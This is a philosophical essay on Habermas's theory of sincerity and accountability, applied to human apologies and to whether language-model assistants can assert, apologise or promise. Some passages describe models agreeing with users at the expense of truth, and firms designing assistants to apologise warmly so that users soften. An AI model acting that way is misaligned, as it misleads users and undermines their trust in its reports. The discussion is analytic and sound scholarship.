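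Philosophers disagree about what asserting something commits a speaker to. In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, Chrisman reports a dispute between Brandom and Katherine Hawley. Brandom thinks speakers take on responsibility for justifying what they assert. Hawley thinks they commit themselves to speaking truthfully, but not to defending the assertion or to withdrawing it if the defence fails. Habermas is on Brandom's side. Chrisman agrees with Brandom about public debate but leaves the question open for other assertions. Hawley's position has some appeal for private messages, because Peter might well find it strange to demand evidence that Joan "knows" how exposed he felt. He would, however, expect her to withdraw the remark if it turned out to be wrong.

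### How sincerity and accountability come apart

A widow finds an unsigned card on her doormat: "Your husband was kind to me when nobody else was. I miss him." The writer means it, but she can't ask how the two knew each other, and she will never find out how the writer behaved afterwards. She may well believe the card, and she risks little by doing so because the writer asks nothing of her. If the card had also said "I'll look after your garden this summer", she would have been unwise to rely on that promise.

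The writer of the card is sincere without being accountable, but the reverse is also possible. The director of a rail company that has cancelled half its trains for a month reads out a statement: "I am deeply sorry. We will refund every season ticket by 30 June." She isn't sorry. She thinks the passengers are making a fuss, and a lawyer chose the words. She is still accountable because everyone knows who she is, she can explain how the refunds will work, and passengers can pursue the company if the money doesn't arrive. When it arrives, she and the company have kept their promise, but the passengers still haven't had a sincere apology.

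These examples also show how the two requirements depend on each other. A person can be sincere without being accountable, but the hearer then can't test the sincerity, since later conduct is evidence only if the hearer knows whose conduct to watch. Accountability is a good substitute for sincerity when people want something that can be delivered without being meant, such as a refund or budget figures, but a poor one when they want regret, gratitude or affection.

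### The case against sincerity in politics

Markovits, a political theorist, thinks public life would benefit from less concern with sincerity. She argues that citizens who care too much about it judge the speaker's candour when they should judge the claim. One of her examples is John McCain's campaign bus from the 2000 American presidential race, which had "Straight Talk Express" painted on its side. Markovits belongs to the school of deliberative democracy, which holds that political decisions become legitimate through argument among citizens, and she takes the sincerity norm mainly from Habermas.

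Markovits grants that in theory a claim to truth differs from a claim to truthfulness. In practice, people have no first-hand knowledge of most public questions, so they believe whoever strikes them as honest. One citizen trusts the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh and another trusts the BBC. The norm of sincerity asks people to be sincere and not to cast doubt on others without cause. Anyone who suspects a speaker of insincerity therefore has to interrupt the conversation and risks looking hostile, so dishonest speakers may never have to answer for themselves. She adds that people's reluctance to seem hostile has particularly affected women's part in political discussion.

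She also thinks the norm rests on too simple a picture of the mind. Someone may support an environmental rule because it is right and also because a relative would make money from it. If they disclosed both motives, many listeners would stop believing in the first. Ironists and satirists often mean several things at once, and may not know exactly what they mean. Markovits draws here on Hannah Arendt, who held that people's motives are hidden from others and mostly from themselves, and who saw the Terror of the French Revolution as an example of where a hunt for hypocrites can lead. Researchers who devised a measure of the quality of political debate left sincerity out because they had no way of knowing who was sincere.

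Markovits's most original point is that when people distrust rhetoric, speakers gain by appearing to use none. She calls this style hyper-sincerity and finds it in the folksy politician and in the self-described realist who claims only to tell people how things are. Machiavelli opened *The Prince* by assuring his reader that he had not ornamented it, and later advised rulers to hide their motives and seem artless. People who speak with open passion or tell stories, often members of groups with little power, come across as manipulative. Markovits would rather have citizens check what public figures say against the facts, ethical norms and the speakers' past words and actions than draw conclusions about their inner lives.

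Chrisman has similar worries and proposes a second ideal alongside sincerity. *Expressive sincerity* is thinking what you say, while *discursive integrity* is taking responsibility for what you say in a way that entitles others to rely on it. In a debate, this means backing up a claim or modifying it when others aren't convinced. He traces the contrast to two views of language. For John Locke, words express ideas already in the speaker's mind. For the American philosopher Charles Peirce, people who assert something become liable to legal or moral penalties if it proves false and they have no good excuse. Someone who answers every objection with "Well, it's just my opinion" may be entirely sincere but lacks integrity. Chrisman also knows philosophers who will defend a thesis for hours and leave him unsure whether they believe it.

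One of his three arguments for caring more about integrity in public debate is that the losing side can accept a majority decision more easily if the winners have given reasons and dealt with objections. A persistent devil's advocate, or an official who defends the use of force on grounds she doesn't believe, may annoy people but can still contribute reasons others can examine.

Integrity also depends less than sincerity does on people knowing their own minds. Many people say they believe burning fossil fuels is dangerous but act as if it weren't. There may be no fact about what they really think, and so none about whether they are sincere, but they can still defend their view or revise it.

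Chrisman also argues that sincere testimony has limited use on contested questions. People can reasonably look up a date on Wikipedia and believe what they find, but to settle a dispute about public policy they need to hear the reasons.

### How a Habermasian can reply

Habermas separates the claim to sincerity from the claim to truth because a sincere speaker can be mistaken, and he never offered sincerity as evidence of truth. Citizens who believe a candidate because he is plain-spoken have accepted a truth claim without asking for grounds, and Habermas would tell them to ask. Markovits points out that, on Habermas's own account, a hearer who accepts one validity claim also acknowledges the other two. But acknowledging a claim only means letting it stand for now, without proof that it is true.

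The argument from mixed motives has a similar answer. A sincerity claim covers the belief, feeling or intention that a person expresses, not their other motives. Habermas's later account also allows speakers to have further aims. The supporter of the environmental rule is therefore sincere when she says it is right, because she believes it is. If she sits on the committee that votes on it, she probably ought to declare her relative's interest too, but that is a question about the norms of her office.

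Chrisman's point about self-knowledge is harder to answer. Habermas's test of sincerity doesn't depend on introspection, even though he gives speakers privileged access to their own inner world, which suggests that they can look and report. For him, whether an intention guides someone depends on how they behave, and Chrisman himself appeals to theories that identify beliefs partly with dispositions to behave in certain ways. Someone who calls flying indefensible and flies every month has not made good her claim to sincerity, whatever she finds when she examines her conscience. Markovits keeps this test too, since she wants people to compare a politician's words and actions, but she won't infer anything deeper from the result. That may be wise in politics, and Habermas could concede it with little damage to his theory.

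Habermas should not concede that discursive integrity is enough. It comes close to what he means by accountability, but he also asks for sincerity. In a footnote, Chrisman mentions a case from the philosopher Mark Lance that shows why. A politician justifies everything he says and gives way to good objections, but never acts on his words because he doesn't believe them. Citizens might learn a lot from debating him, but they couldn't sensibly vote for him, because they would have no idea what he would do in office.

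Markovits also states in a footnote that she isn't concerned with personal relations, and Chrisman suspects that sincerity matters most among family and friends, who depend on each other constantly and in many ways. Their arguments therefore barely apply to Joan's apology. Nobody can usefully apologise as a devil's advocate, though someone can usefully argue that way for a tax he opposes. Joan is telling Peter how she regards what she did to him, not offering a premise for joint reasoning, and good reasons can't make up for it if she doesn't regard it that way.

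Part of Markovits's criticism still holds. Habermas explains what hearers assume about a speaker and how they could test those assumptions, but not how well they judge sincerity before they have tested it. If they judge by style, they will often be wrong, because people can learn to sound plain and heartfelt, and a language model can now produce the same style for anyone who asks.

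## Why Habermas calls these conditions unavoidable

Habermas holds that people who talk in order to reach an understanding have to suppose that the others are sincere, even when they are not. He isn't estimating how honest people are, so his claim that communication presupposes sincerity is consistent with the fact that readers often misjudge who is sincere.

For example, a visitor who asks a stranger the way to the station must suppose that he will say what he believes. This supposition may be false, because the stranger may enjoy misdirecting people. But without it she would not be asking the way. She might be making conversation or testing his accent.

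Habermas calls presuppositions like this counterfactual because people have to make them even though reality often falls short of them. Consani explains that Habermas compares the presupposition of accountability to Kant's idea of freedom, which people also have to take for granted when they act. Unlike Kant's idea, though, Habermas's supposition can be shown by experience to be false in a particular case. If Peter finds out that Joan lied about Friday, he will stop taking her word. But he probably found out from someone else, such as the accounts team in an email, and by believing them he makes the same supposition about them.

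A survey showing that half of all office apologies are insincere would therefore not refute Habermas. How often the supposition holds still matters a little, since he also says that experience has confirmed it many times. It is hard to see how people could keep making it if it were nearly always false.

People show that they make the supposition by how they behave when it is in doubt. One of Habermas's examples is a host who tells a long story late in the evening to stop a guest from leaving. If a host has no such aim but thinks the guest suspects one, he will hurry to explain himself or apologise. He would have no need to do so if the guest had never supposed that he was simply telling a story.

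### No substitute for talking

Habermas's broadest argument that these conditions are unavoidable starts from what any society needs to continue. Its members have to coordinate their actions. They also have to pass on to their children what they know and which rules they recognise, and raise them to be people others can deal with. Habermas calls this second task symbolic reproduction.

Money and official power can coordinate some of what people do, but they can't replace talk in bringing up children or settling which rules deserve respect. A parent can pay a child to tidy a room but not to find the tidying rule fair. To agree that a rule is fair, people have to give reasons and let others reject them. Habermas argues that people who exchange reasons have to suppose that the others mean what they say and can answer for it. Nobody who lives among other people can therefore do without these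 suppositions altogether.

These conditions are necessary only in a weak sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Human beings might never have developed language, and Habermas may have described its presuppositions wrongly. But he argues that people who do have language can't give it up. A chess player has to accept that bishops move diagonally but can always stop playing chess. In an essay from 1983, Habermas imagines a sceptic who refuses to argue about morality. The sceptic can stay out of philosophical discussions, but he still has to talk to people in everyday life. Habermas thinks the sceptic could escape that kind of life only through suicide or serious mental illness.

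Habermas seems right that people can't opt out of language as a whole, but this doesn't show that anyone has to be sincere in a given message. Speakers still can't decide how others will take their words. If Joan sends Peter an apology, he can question whether she means it, even if she has privately decided that the question doesn't apply.

The argument also depends on whether Habermas is right about what people must suppose in order to communicate. A good deal of useful communication needs honest belief and accountability but no particular emotion. Railway staff, for example, can keep a timetable accurate and answer for its mistakes without having any feelings about the trains.

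### Contradicting oneself by speaking

Habermas identifies the presuppositions speakers can't avoid by looking for performative contradictions, a test he shares with his colleague Karl-Otto Apel. A performative contradiction occurs when what someone says conflicts with what they have to take for granted in saying it. The standard example, from the British philosopher G. E. Moore, is "It is raining but I don't believe it."

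The two halves of Moore's sentence are compatible. It may be raining while the speaker believes it is dry, and anyone else could report this about her without oddity. She could also say it about herself in the past tense: "It was raining but I didn't believe it." The trouble arises only when she asserts it in the present tense. By asserting that it is raining, she claims to believe it, so when she adds that she doesn't, she contradicts a claim she made by the act of asserting.

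Habermas gives a subtler example, in which someone says he finally convinced a friend of something by lying to her. Habermas thinks "convinced" is the wrong word. The speaker talked her into it, but convincing someone involves giving her reasons she can examine, and his lie prevented her from doing that.

Habermas uses the test to draw up rules for discourse. Some concern who may speak, for example that anyone capable of taking part may do so and may question any assertion. Others require sincerity and accountability. Participants should assert only what they believe and, when asked to justify an assertion, do so or explain why they won't.

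Apel went further and argued that the test provides an ultimate justification for a minimal ethics, since nobody can argue against the rules without relying on them. Habermas rejected this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a performative contradiction helps identify a rule but doesn't justify it.

Ordinary liars also pass the test, which limits its practical use. If Joan feels no regret, she will write "I'm sorry", not "I'm sorry, but I don't regret it", and her apology will conflict only with what she keeps to herself.

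### Concealed and open strategic action

Concealed strategic action depends on the speaker hiding something, as a liar does, and it works only because the hearer believes the speaker seeks understanding. In Habermas's example, a man asks a woman to give some money to an acquaintance of his, and she does. The acquaintance's wife is pleased, an effect the man may have hoped for and could have mentioned without risking a refusal. But the acquaintance uses the money to prepare a burglary, as the man intended, and the woman would have refused if she had known.

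Only the burglary makes this a case of concealed strategic action. The test is whether the speaker could declare the aim and still achieve it. Joan may apologise to Peter partly because she misses having lunch with him, and she could tell him so. If she feels no regret and apologises only to stop him from complaining to her manager, telling him that would likely defeat her aim.

Habermas doesn't treat every indirect remark as strategic. People who don't yet share enough to speak plainly often begin with hints, and he counts these as part of communicative action as long as everyone treats the whole exchange as an attempt to reach understanding.

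In open strategic action, the speaker doesn't pretend to seek agreement. A bank robber who points a gun at a cashier and shouts "Hands up!" isn't asking her to judge whether his demand is justified. Suppose the woman in Habermas's example learns about the burglary, and the man says that unless she pays he will tell the police how deeply she is already involved. He has moved from concealed to open strategic action, which changes how she can reply. She could have refused his request by saying, "No, you have no right to ask that of me," but she can resist the threat by saying, "No, you have nothing you can use against me," which disputes his power rather than his right. She still has to judge whether he would go to the police, but she can do that from his interests without taking his word.

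Bargaining usually mixes strategic and communicative action. When a man selling a used car says he can't go below £4,000, the buyer expects a bluff, and the seller knows it. When he says he replaced the brakes last year, the buyer relies on that being true. If he is lying, he is engaging in concealed strategic action within an openly strategic conversation.

Concealed strategic action also differs from self-deception. Gross (2010), in *Systematically Distorted Communication*, builds on Habermas's distinction between manipulators, who deceive others about what they are doing, and people who deceive themselves about it. One of his examples is American doctors whose prescribing has become biased by drug companies' promotions. Such a doctor may recommend a drug believing that she is following the evidence. She isn't manipulating her patient, but the companies may have manipulated her, so their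 strategy can affect the patient even though she isn't knowingly hiding anything from him.

Gross takes another example from Victor Klemperer, a German scholar born to a rabbi's family, who escaped deportation in the chaos after the bombing of Dresden. While fleeing, he befriended a pharmacist who disliked the Nazis and resented Hitler's contempt for other nations. After an air raid she told him that it was "a Jewish war after all". Gross plausibly sees this as self-deception, but Habermas's definition also requires the speaker to be unknowingly pursuing a goal of her own. The pharmacist seems only to have repeated what she had heard for years.

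### Does lying depend on honesty?

Concealed strategic action is also the basis of Habermas's second argument, that strategic uses of language are "parasitic" on its original use, which is to reach understanding. The woman hands over the money because she understood the request and accepted it, taking the man to be asking in good faith. His plan would have failed if she hadn't. Deceivers therefore depend on sincere speech, much as forgers can pass off false banknotes because people are used to accepting real ones. The dependence is one-way, since a sincere request doesn't need anybody to be lying.

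The most common objection is that Habermas builds his conclusion into his terms. In Austin's work, almost any effect of saying something could be perlocutionary, including convincing a listener with a good argument. Habermas at first reserved the term for effects the speaker has to hide, and linked illocutionary aims to communicative action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then practically presupposed what he wanted to prove. His usage has obvious counterexamples. Audiences know that a comedian wants to make them laugh, and they laugh anyway. Steinhoff's *The Philosophy of Jürgen Habermas* (2009) mentions seduction, which may succeed even when the other person sees what is going on.

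The burglary example comes from a 1988 essay in which Habermas softened his earlier position, holding that only one of three kinds of perlocutionary effect has to stay hidden. This makes his account more accurate but weakens his argument. It is close to a truism that a deception fails once the hearer sees through it, and this explains little about strategic uses of language in which nothing is hidden. Plot, in *A Critique of Habermas’s Contribution to Democratic Theory*, finds the division between communicative and strategic action too sharp for politics, where he thinks the two are intertwined.

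Steinhoff thinks that even the argument about deception fails, because the deceiver exploits the hearer's belief that the speaker is sincere, and a belief isn't a use of language. The comparison with forgery supports him up to a point. A swindler can sell banknotes from a country that doesn't exist, as long as buyers believe the notes are real. But the buyers believe him because they have handled genuine money all their lives. Similarly, if nobody had ever spoken sincerely, it would be a mystery why anyone believed that speakers were sincere. So Steinhoff seems right that a particular lie doesn't depend on any particular sincere utterance, but lying in general could still depend on a practice in which people often mean what they say.

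Steinhoff also denies that people learn language through talk aimed at agreement. Habermas himself concedes that children first meet demands as orders backed by sanctions. A mother who holds up a bottle and says "here's the bottle" isn't asking her baby to accept claims to truth, rightness and sincerity. But she does say "bottle" when there is a bottle. If adults named things at random, children couldn't learn words from them. Learning a language therefore seems to require that other people mostly use words in line with what they think, which is much less than Habermas asks of speakers who want to reach an understanding.

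Steinhoff's larger claim is that communicative action depends on purposive action, rather than the reverse. People usually try to reach an understanding in order to get something done, so communicative action is one way of pursuing goals. He remarks that a surgeon can't operate unless someone mops her forehead, but nobody concludes that mopping ranks above surgery. He adds that people have to eat before they can talk, and eating is a purposive activity. These points count against ranking communicative action above strategic action merely because strategic actors need it. They have less force against the claim that strategic reasoning alone can't explain how language works, and the point about eating is irrelevant to that claim.

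### Heath's argument from strategic reasoning

Heath (2001) defends this last claim in *Communicative Action and Rational Choice* without relying on Habermas's use of speech act theory. He challenges rational choice theory, which models people as choosing whatever best serves their preferences given what they expect others to do. If a model of purely strategic agents could explain language, Habermas would have no reason to treat communicative action as distinct from strategic action.

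Game theory, the branch of rational choice theory that deals with interaction, shows why they have trouble doing so. Suppose that Joan gains if Peter believes he'll have the figures by Friday, whether or not she means to send them. If she is purely strategic, she will promise Friday in either case. Peter can work this out, so her promise gives him no information and he ignores it. Strategic agents communicate more successfully when their interests coincide, as when two friends have lost each other in a crowd and both want to meet. But even then there is a stable outcome in which each ignores the other, because neither has a reason to listen to uninformative messages or to send informative ones that will be ignored. The friends' preferences don't determine which outcome they will reach. They can arrange to meet at the fountain because they already share the practice of using "the fountain"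 to refer to it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heath concludes that strategic action cannot account for language use, which supports Habermas's view that strategic action presupposes communicative action and not the reverse. *Can Strategic Reasoning Alone Account for the Formation of Social Norms?* (2010), a discussion of Heath's book, reports that he thinks Habermas's criticism of instrumental reasoning doesn't go far enough. Heath proposes a theory of rational action in which people also act on norms. On such a view, Peter can learn something from Joan's promise because she may be someone who keeps promises, and not only someone who calculates whether to keep this one.

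A defender of strategic reasoning could answer that Joan has to work with Peter for years and would be foolish to ruin her reputation. That may well explain why she sends the figures, but it doesn't so easily explain how her words came to count as a promise. Joan can have a reputation for keeping promises only if people can already tell what she has promised.

According to the encyclopedia, most commentators think Habermas failed to prove that communicative action is the basic form. The part of his argument that matters for messages is less ambitious and seems defensible. Someone who sends an insincere apology usually needs the reader to believe it is sincere to get what she wants.

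### When a false supposition becomes a wrong

On Habermas's view, the fact that speakers must suppose sincerity doesn't by itself show that an insincere apology wrongs its reader. Consani contrasts him with Kant on this point. For Kant, practical reason determines what people must do, whereas Habermas holds that communicative rationality by itself imposes no obligation, even in moral matters. The "must" here refers to an assumption needed for an activity to make sense, not a duty, as when we say that a burglar must suppose that the owners are out.

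Ordinary cases show that concealing a strategic aim is neither necessary nor sufficient for wronging someone. Suppose a woman asks a friend to come over at eight to help her move a wardrobe, and he arrives to find a surprise birthday party. She acted strategically and had to conceal it for her plan to work, but hardly anyone would say that she wronged him. A blackmailer, by contrast, may be frank about what he wants and what he will do if he doesn't get it. He then exploits no false belief in his good faith, but what he does is still wrong.

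A liar doesn't have to be irrational either. Steinhoff describes a bank robber who sincerely believes that robbing banks is immoral, can give reasons for thinking so, and robs the bank anyway with a bad conscience. This casts doubt on his morals but not necessarily on his reasoning. Likewise, a liar who counts on the hearer's trust may understand the presuppositions of communication better than most people.

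The argument that societies can't do without communication doesn't establish the missing duty either. The philosopher Herbert Schnädelbach objected early on that explaining how a society functions is not the same as justifying its norms. Even if widespread lying would damage everyone, one false apology won't, and the person who sends it may ask why society's needs should matter to her.

We need a moral premise to conclude that Joan wronged Peter from the fact that she misled him about her regret. The premise could be, roughly, that it is wrong to get people to rely on your sincerity when you aren't sincere, if they could reasonably object to the pretence. The friend with the birthday has no objection once he knows, but Peter does if he dropped a justified complaint because he believed Joan was sorry.

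Habermas himself would draw such a premise from the principle of universalisation, part of his discourse ethics. Under this principle, a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept the foreseeable consequences of its general observance for everyone's interests, and would prefer them to those of the known alternatives. People could hardly accept a norm that let them feign regret whenever it got them out of trouble, because everyone is sometimes the injured party and would then lose much of what an apology gives them. They could easily accept a norm allowing pretences for surprise parties.

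The principle needs support. Habermas proposed to derive it from the rules of discourse together with an idea of what it means to justify a norm, so he didn't rely on the presuppositions of speech alone. Steinhoff thinks the derivation fails, but the premise about false sincerity doesn't depend on it. Kantians might object that Joan took over Peter's decision about whether to forgive her. Consequentialists might count what he lost by believing her. They will disagree about some cases, such as when a false apology comforts Peter and he never discovers it was false.

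Whichever premise we adopt, we need to know what the hearer relied on. Peter relied on Joan's regret and on her willingness to take responsibility for Friday. He may also have relied on her having written the words herself, and whether he did matters a good deal if she hid that a language model wrote them.

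## Whether a language model can raise claims of its own

Instead of asking Joan, Peter might put his question to the assistant in his company's accounting software, a language model that can read the ledger and send email. On Tuesday it gives Friday as the closing date. On Wednesday it writes, "The accounts close on Monday. I'm sorry I gave you the wrong date. I'll email you the figures as soon as they're final." Peter knows that a program produced these sentences, so nobody is deceiving him about their source. If Joan had written them, they would be an assertion, an apology and a promise. It is less clear what they are when the assistant writes them, or whom Peter can complain to if one of them turns out to be false.

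### Monti's case against the model

In 2024, Monti developed a Habermasian answer, starting from what Habermas had written about computers. Habermas rejected the popular comparison of the mind with software because it leaves out that people come to have minds by growing up among others who speak to them and ask them for reasons. Monti thinks this objection applies less well to language models than to older programs, because developers train the models on an enormous written record of people talking to each other, and the models produce new text instead of stored replies. He was therefore willing to call them authors, though not communicative agents, meaning speakers who raise claims and answer for them.

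His main reason is that each validity claim rests on a relation between the speaker and one of Habermas's three worlds, and a model has none of these relations. Its statements of fact come from claims people made in its training texts, and it has no experience of its own to check them against. Whether a remark is appropriate depends on relationships between people who share a lifeworld, and the model has no such relationships. It says "I'm sorry" because it was designed to imitate human conversation, and we know of no inner state behind the words.

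The point about facts has weakened since then. Peter's assistant looked up the closing date in the ledger just before answering, and Joan would have looked in the same place. Monti can still say that Joan knows what a closing date is because she has lived through several, and perhaps that matters. But this argument is about how well the model understands its words, since it plainly has something to check them against.

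The point about rightness has held up better. If Joan forgets the figures, Peter can reproach her partly because he has covered for her in the past and expects to sit next to her again in March. The assistant can use the right tone with a finance director and cite the policy that lets it release the figures, but Peter would probably not think it owed him a favour for past help.

In a revised version of the argument, Monti's *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is a speaker's implicit knowledge of the rules of a language, and performance is what the speaker does with the language on a given occasion. Habermas modelled communicative competence on Chomsky's idea, adding the know-how people need to raise claims with each other. In human speakers, a long record of good performance is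 about the best possible evidence of competence. Monti thinks this link does not hold for language models. He calls them "linguistic machines" and argues that they give a communicative performance without full communicative competence.

He also argues that communicative agents can step back from a rule they have been following and reject it for reasons, and that models can't. If developers ban certain words, he says, a chatbot can't use those words, and it can't contest or revise the ban. He seems wrong about contesting, since a current chatbot will readily draft a good objection to one of its own rules if a user asks. However, the objection usually doesn't change what the chatbot does next, and when it does, developers tend to treat the change as a fault. By contrast, a press officer who persuaded herself to reject a rule might break it openly or resign.

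### Hila's asymmetrical agents

Angjelin Hila starts from the same theory and gives the models more credit. He calls them "asymmetrical communicative agents", which meet the behavioural conditions for communicative action but not the intentional ones, in a paper that *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (Springer Nature Research Communities, 2026) introduces to general readers. The assistant behaves recognisably like a speaker when it answers questions, offers reasons when Peter challenges it, and withdraws a date that proves wrong. But according to Hila, it lacks a full "cognitive-volitional" complex, roughly the combination of understanding and will that would make the behaviour its own.

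Hila concludes that models can't yet perform illocutionary acts, though they have considerable perlocutionary effects. Peter may feel mollified when he reads the assistant's "I'm sorry", for instance, although on this view nobody has apologised to him. This is unusual because when Joan mollifies Peter by apologising, the effect depends on his accepting the apology. The assistant's words presumably mollify him because he has spent his life responding to those words from people.

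Hila also thinks that because models lack a will, others can easily co-opt them for strategic action. For example, a software firm that wants fewer complaints could instruct its assistant to apologise early and warmly, and the assistant would generate the same apology it would generate for a firm that regretted its mistakes.

Monti and Hila disagree mainly about what to call the things models do, but Habermas's own definitions support Monti. He separates communicative from strategic action by the attitude of the people involved, and a confidence trickster, who acts strategically, also answers questions, offers reasons and withdraws what he can't defend. Meeting the behavioural conditions therefore doesn't amount to even partial communicative action. Hila's gradualism, on which a system could come to meet the missing conditions by degrees, is more plausible for less demanding speech acts,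 such as plain statements of fact.

### Whether a program can assert anything

Philosophers working outside Habermas's theory have asked a narrower question, whether a chatbot can make an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements. First, the system's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning that part of their purpose is to be true. A model trained only to continue text doesn't meet this requirement, because the purpose of its outputs is to be likely, but further training for correctness may give them a descriptive function. Second, because assertion is a social practice with norms, the people who deal with the system must be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn think that even models with the further training fail the second requirement.

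According to Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024), sanction in this sense requires that hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Peter can keep track of how often the assistant is wrong. Human ratings during training shape what models write, so models may be sensitive to their credibility in some sense. But it isn't clear that anything is bad for a model. Butlin and Viebahn compare a model with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but nobody has punished it, and it still isn't asserting the temperature.

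Williams and Bayne think that both sides have a good case. In favour of chatbot assertion, they observe that people keep using chatbots because the outputs are informative often enough, so informing people is arguably part of what the outputs are for. Chatbots also seem to switch between kinds of speech act. Readers complain when a chatbot invents a court case in answer to a legal question, but not when it invents one for a short story, which makes sense only if the legal answer presents something as fact. Chatbots also mostly defend what they have said, avoid contradicting it a moment later and retract it if the evidence goes the other way, as people expect of someone who has made an assertion.

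Assertion, however, arguably requires understanding, beliefs and intentions, a grasp of what the hearer thinks, and the right relation to the norms of asserting. Williams and Bayne reply that models may have each of these in part. On beliefs, they describe experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers altered activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. A model with such internal states has something at least a little like a belief, so one can ask whether its output matches that state.

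Some philosophers deal with the conflict by treating the chatbot as a proxy. In an example that Williams and Bayne take from Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for the request. However, no one plays the father's role for an ordinary chatbot, since no person decided to tell Peter anything about Monday. Others say that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who talks. Williams and Bayne object that this gives a chatbot the same status as a pocket calculator.

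They propose that chatbots, like small children, are "proto-asserters". A toddler whose parent asks what she did today may answer "zoo!", and it seems fussy to insist that she has or hasn't asserted that she went to the zoo. She is on the way to asserting, as a child who manages three steps is on the way to walking.

This looks right as a description of how the ability develops, but it is less helpful about commitment. Nobody holds the toddler responsible for whether "zoo!" is true, and a visitor who needs to know where the family went asks her mother. Adults turn children into full speakers partly by holding them to a little more of what they say each year. Developers train the assistant to be more accurate, much as one recalibrates a thermometer, but nobody is bringing it up to answer for its promises.

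In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues on moral grounds that current models don't make assertions. When an assertion goes well, the speaker gives the hearer her word and cares about getting things right for him. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Anyone who receives this respect must return it, because benefiting from it without reciprocating is "mooching". If models had discursive respect for us, we would owe it to them. Almotahari holds that we don't owe them this respect, and concludes that they lack it and so can't assert.

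The argument works backwards from what people owe to machines, which is itself in dispute. Someone who thinks that models do try to get things right for their users might conclude that we owe them some consideration after all. But Almotahari is right that when Peter takes Joan's word, he relies on her caring whether he ends up with the wrong date, and that he can't take this for granted with the assistant.

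### Nobody to hold to the promise

If the figures never arrive, Peter has a practical problem, however assertion is defined. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, describes it as a new kind of responsibility gap. The familiar kind arises when a self-driving car injures someone and it is unclear who should take the blame. Löhr's kind arises from speech acts such as promises, which commit one party to another and entitle the second party to rely on that commitment. Peter appears to have such an entitlement against the assistant, but nobody seems to have the corresponding commitment.

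Löhr argues that treating chatbots as proxies doesn't close this gap, and that the chatbot itself is the best candidate for the responsibility. If so, either chatbots don't speak and people are badly mistaken about what they are reading, or people need to broaden their idea of responsibility to include chatbots.

The size of the gap depends on who deployed the chatbot. Williams and Bayne mention a case from Green and Michel in which a police department runs a system that issues traffic fines and endorses whatever it issues, so the department has in effect fined the driver. Peter's case may be similar, because his company installed the assistant for this purpose, and if it emails him the wrong figures, the finance department will have to sort it out. But when a general-purpose chatbot writes "I promise this will get easier" to a stranger, the sentence has the form of a promise, although no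 person or organisation has made one. Here the first half of Löhr's dilemma seems the right one to accept.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that making language models more capable won't bring them any closer to raising claims of their own. He builds on Brandom's account of conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which speakers keep track of what each has committed themselves to and is entitled to claim. To have a commitment is to occupy a position in that practice, where others can challenge you and impose sanctions, and you bear the consequences if they withdraw your entitlement. People assess a model's sentences, but the model isn't one of the scorekeepers. Fenoglio holds that no test of behaviour could show that a model has such a position, because a position isn't a skill.

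Other positions work in the same way, so it need not be suspicious that no evidence could ever count against this view. Examining someone's knowledge of the law can't show that she is a judge, because somebody has to appoint her. People could presumably create a position for machines, as they have for companies, which have no minds of their own but can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do this for artificial systems. An assistant with a bank account and compulsory insurance might be liable to Peter for late figures, though liability wouldn't make it feel any more regret.

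Leighton makes a related distinction between norm-sensitivity, the capacity to track and adapt to the norms of a language, and norm-responsibility, the capacity to own commitments and be accountable. He concludes from a technical analysis of how language models work that they have norm-sensitivity but not norm-responsibility. If Fenoglio is right, such an analysis can show that a model lacks some ability that responsible speakers need, but it can't determine on its own who is responsible.

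### Why a chatbot's apology is empty

When the assistant says "I'm sorry I gave you the wrong date," it does some of what an apology should do. It admits the error, so Peter knows which date to disregard, and it gives a correction. The argument for calling the apology empty is that an apology should also contain something more.

Joan's apology came from the person who let Peter down, expressed regret and led him to expect better of her. The assistant can count as the source of its error, since it generated the wrong date, but there is no good reason to think that it regrets anything. Its apology also doesn't make the error less likely to recur. Unless the software saves a note of the mistake, the assistant that answers Peter next week will use the same fixed parameters and be just as likely to give the wrong date.

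A chatbot's apology isn't good evidence that it made a mistake, because models are known to agree with users at the expense of the truth. If Peter had wrongly insisted that the accounts closed on Thursday, the assistant might still have apologised. Joan may also apologise to keep the peace, but she would know that she was doing so, and Peter could find out.

Everybody may know this already. A sign on a broken lift that reads "Sorry for the inconvenience" deceives no one, and people prefer it to a bare "Out of order". But readers take the sign to come from the building's management, which can regret the inconvenience and mend the lift. The assistant writes "I'm sorry" as though it felt the regret itself, and no manager chose to apologise to Peter on this occasion. The sentence is harmless as long as Peter reads it as politeness. It becomes misleading if he softens towards the software because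 it seemed to feel bad, and a company that designs its assistant to produce this effect is itself engaging in concealed strategic action.

### Comparing a model's words with what it does

Monti's argument about sincerity included a premise that is no longer true. He wrote in 2024 that a speaker vindicates a sincerity claim by acting consistently with it, and that language models have no "actions" to show beyond their writing. This was nearly true at the time. Developers now run models as agents, whose output can open files, run programs, send messages and spend money, sometimes for hours or days without a person stepping in. Peter's assistant wrote that it would email the figures, and Peter can see on Monday evening whether it does.

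The 2026 version omits the remark about actions, and Monti says there that the test doesn't apply because the systems have no internal subjective states. This makes the argument harder both to refute and to establish. Anyone could see that a chatbot in a text box only wrote text, but people disagree about whether a model has inner states, and of what kind.

Peter can test the assistant better than he can test Joan in one respect. He does not see most of what Joan does on Monday, but software can log every file it opened and every command it ran, so he can check the assistant's own report against the log.

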